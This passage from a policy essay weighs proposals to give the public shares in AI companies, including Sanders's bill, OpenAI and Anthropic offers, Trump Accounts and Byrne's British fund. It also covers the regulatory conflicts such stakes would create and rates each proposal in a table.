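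The Treasury's chosen financial agent holds the accounts at first. Families will later be able to move them to a private broker, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Moving an account would make it harder for an official to interfere with it, although a government can still order a broker to freeze assets.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

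In early 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks with the government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the donation at 1–5% of the company and reported that discussions had been going on for more than a year. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Sanders that the public should own equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake.

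At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November, a 5% stake would be worth about $62 billion. Distributing 5% of that each year would give each American about $9.

Anthropic has supported national wealth funds with stakes in AI, among other policies. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentioned universal capital accounts as another option. Congress would control such a basic income.

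In October Anthropic announced that it plans to put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The fund would be an entity within the company, and Anthropic would control it. The fund might support nonprofits or give money to "specific populations," but it will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported on October 20 in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither company had settled how its plan would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

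Anthropic's fund would currently rank as philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale, because nobody outside the company could insist on a payment. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when asked after Musk's pledge, did not say whether it would give shares directly to Americans.

### A British plan to trade public assets for shares

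DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take stock from private companies. Sanders answers that AI is also a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's collective work. People who accept his premise could still disagree about whether it justifies taking half the stock of a company that makes chips or runs data centers.

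Liam Byrne, a senior Labour member of the British parliament, has a plan that largely avoids this dispute. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company succeed. For example, the government could ask for shares in return for a faster connection to the electricity grid, for which some companies face waits until 2033. This would give Britain some leverage even over foreign companies.

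Byrne would build on the government's existing Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British companies like a venture capital fund and has a budget of £500 million (UKTN's *UK government launches 500m sovereign AI unit*, 2026). Paying out 5% of that budget annually would give each British resident about 36 pence a year, so the fund would have to be far larger before it could support anyone. Byrne was still campaigning for the fund in September, when he compared AI to the North Sea oil wealth that he thinks Britain squandered (Politics Home's *Senior Labour MP Says UK Must Not Repeat North Sea Oil Mistakes*, 2026).

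### Can a government regulate companies it partly owns?

DeHaven argues that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot be neutral toward them, because it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute them. Officials who needed AI dividends to fund a popular payment might hesitate to enforce an expensive safety rule. Byrne's plan would raise a similar problem if companies that gave the government shares moved ahead of others in the queue for electricity.

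Voters would have the same conflict of interest, and it would grow with their payments. Suppose a safety rule reduced both the value of AI companies and the payments by 10%. Under Sanders's estimate, each person would lose about $100 a year, which most people might accept for safer AI. If Dana's whole $24,000 came from AI shares, she would lose $2,400. A fund that invested across the whole economy, or abroad as Norway's does, would give her less reason to oppose the rule.

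Companies may see this conflict as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation. For example, if a strict law would halve a company's value, and a public stake made that law 10 percentage points less likely, the stake would save the company 5% of its value on average, enough to cover a 5% donation. This does not show that either company has that motive, but it is a reason to examine the terms of any gift.

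Supporters of public ownership reply that shareholders can restrain companies as well as profit from them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits of such stakes. Sanders wants the public to be able to say no to harmful AI, and his bill would let the fund's directors put public goals ahead of profit.

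A good economic argument supports this view. Suppose a new product would earn a company $10 billion but cost the public $15 billion through accidents and lost jobs. Private shareholders would gain the $10 billion and bear little of the harm. If the public owned half the company, it would gain $5 billion and still suffer most of the $15 billion loss, so commissioners acting for the public should vote against the product, which they could do before regulators had written a rule.

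The argument assumes that the commissioners act for the public. A president who could fire them might care more about dividends before the next election than about accidents several years later. Public ownership could therefore make companies safer or weaken regulation, depending largely on who controls the votes.

### The proposals and the four powers

The table rates how well each proposal would protect recipients from arbitrary use of each power.

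| Proposal | To fund payments | To set their size | To decide who gets them | To move or stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Moderate: the fund would own the shares, but companies might pay no dividends | Weak: Congress decides | Weak: Congress decides | Undecided |
| OpenAI's donation | Weak: the company chooses whether to give | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Trump administration's stakes | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
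| Donated shares in Trump Accounts | Weak before the gift, strong afterward | Weak: donors and stock prices decide | Weak: donors can choose which children benefit | Moderate: families can later choose a broker |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Weak: stockholders must approve it | Weak: the company decides | Weak: the company decides | Undecided |
| Byrne's British fund | Moderate: the government would have assets to trade | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

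Sanders could improve the weak ratings by specifying who qualifies, setting a formula for the amount and making the appropriation permanent. Dana could then sue if an official withheld her share. She would still get nothing in a year when the companies paid no dividends, unless the law let the fund sell stock or draw on savings.
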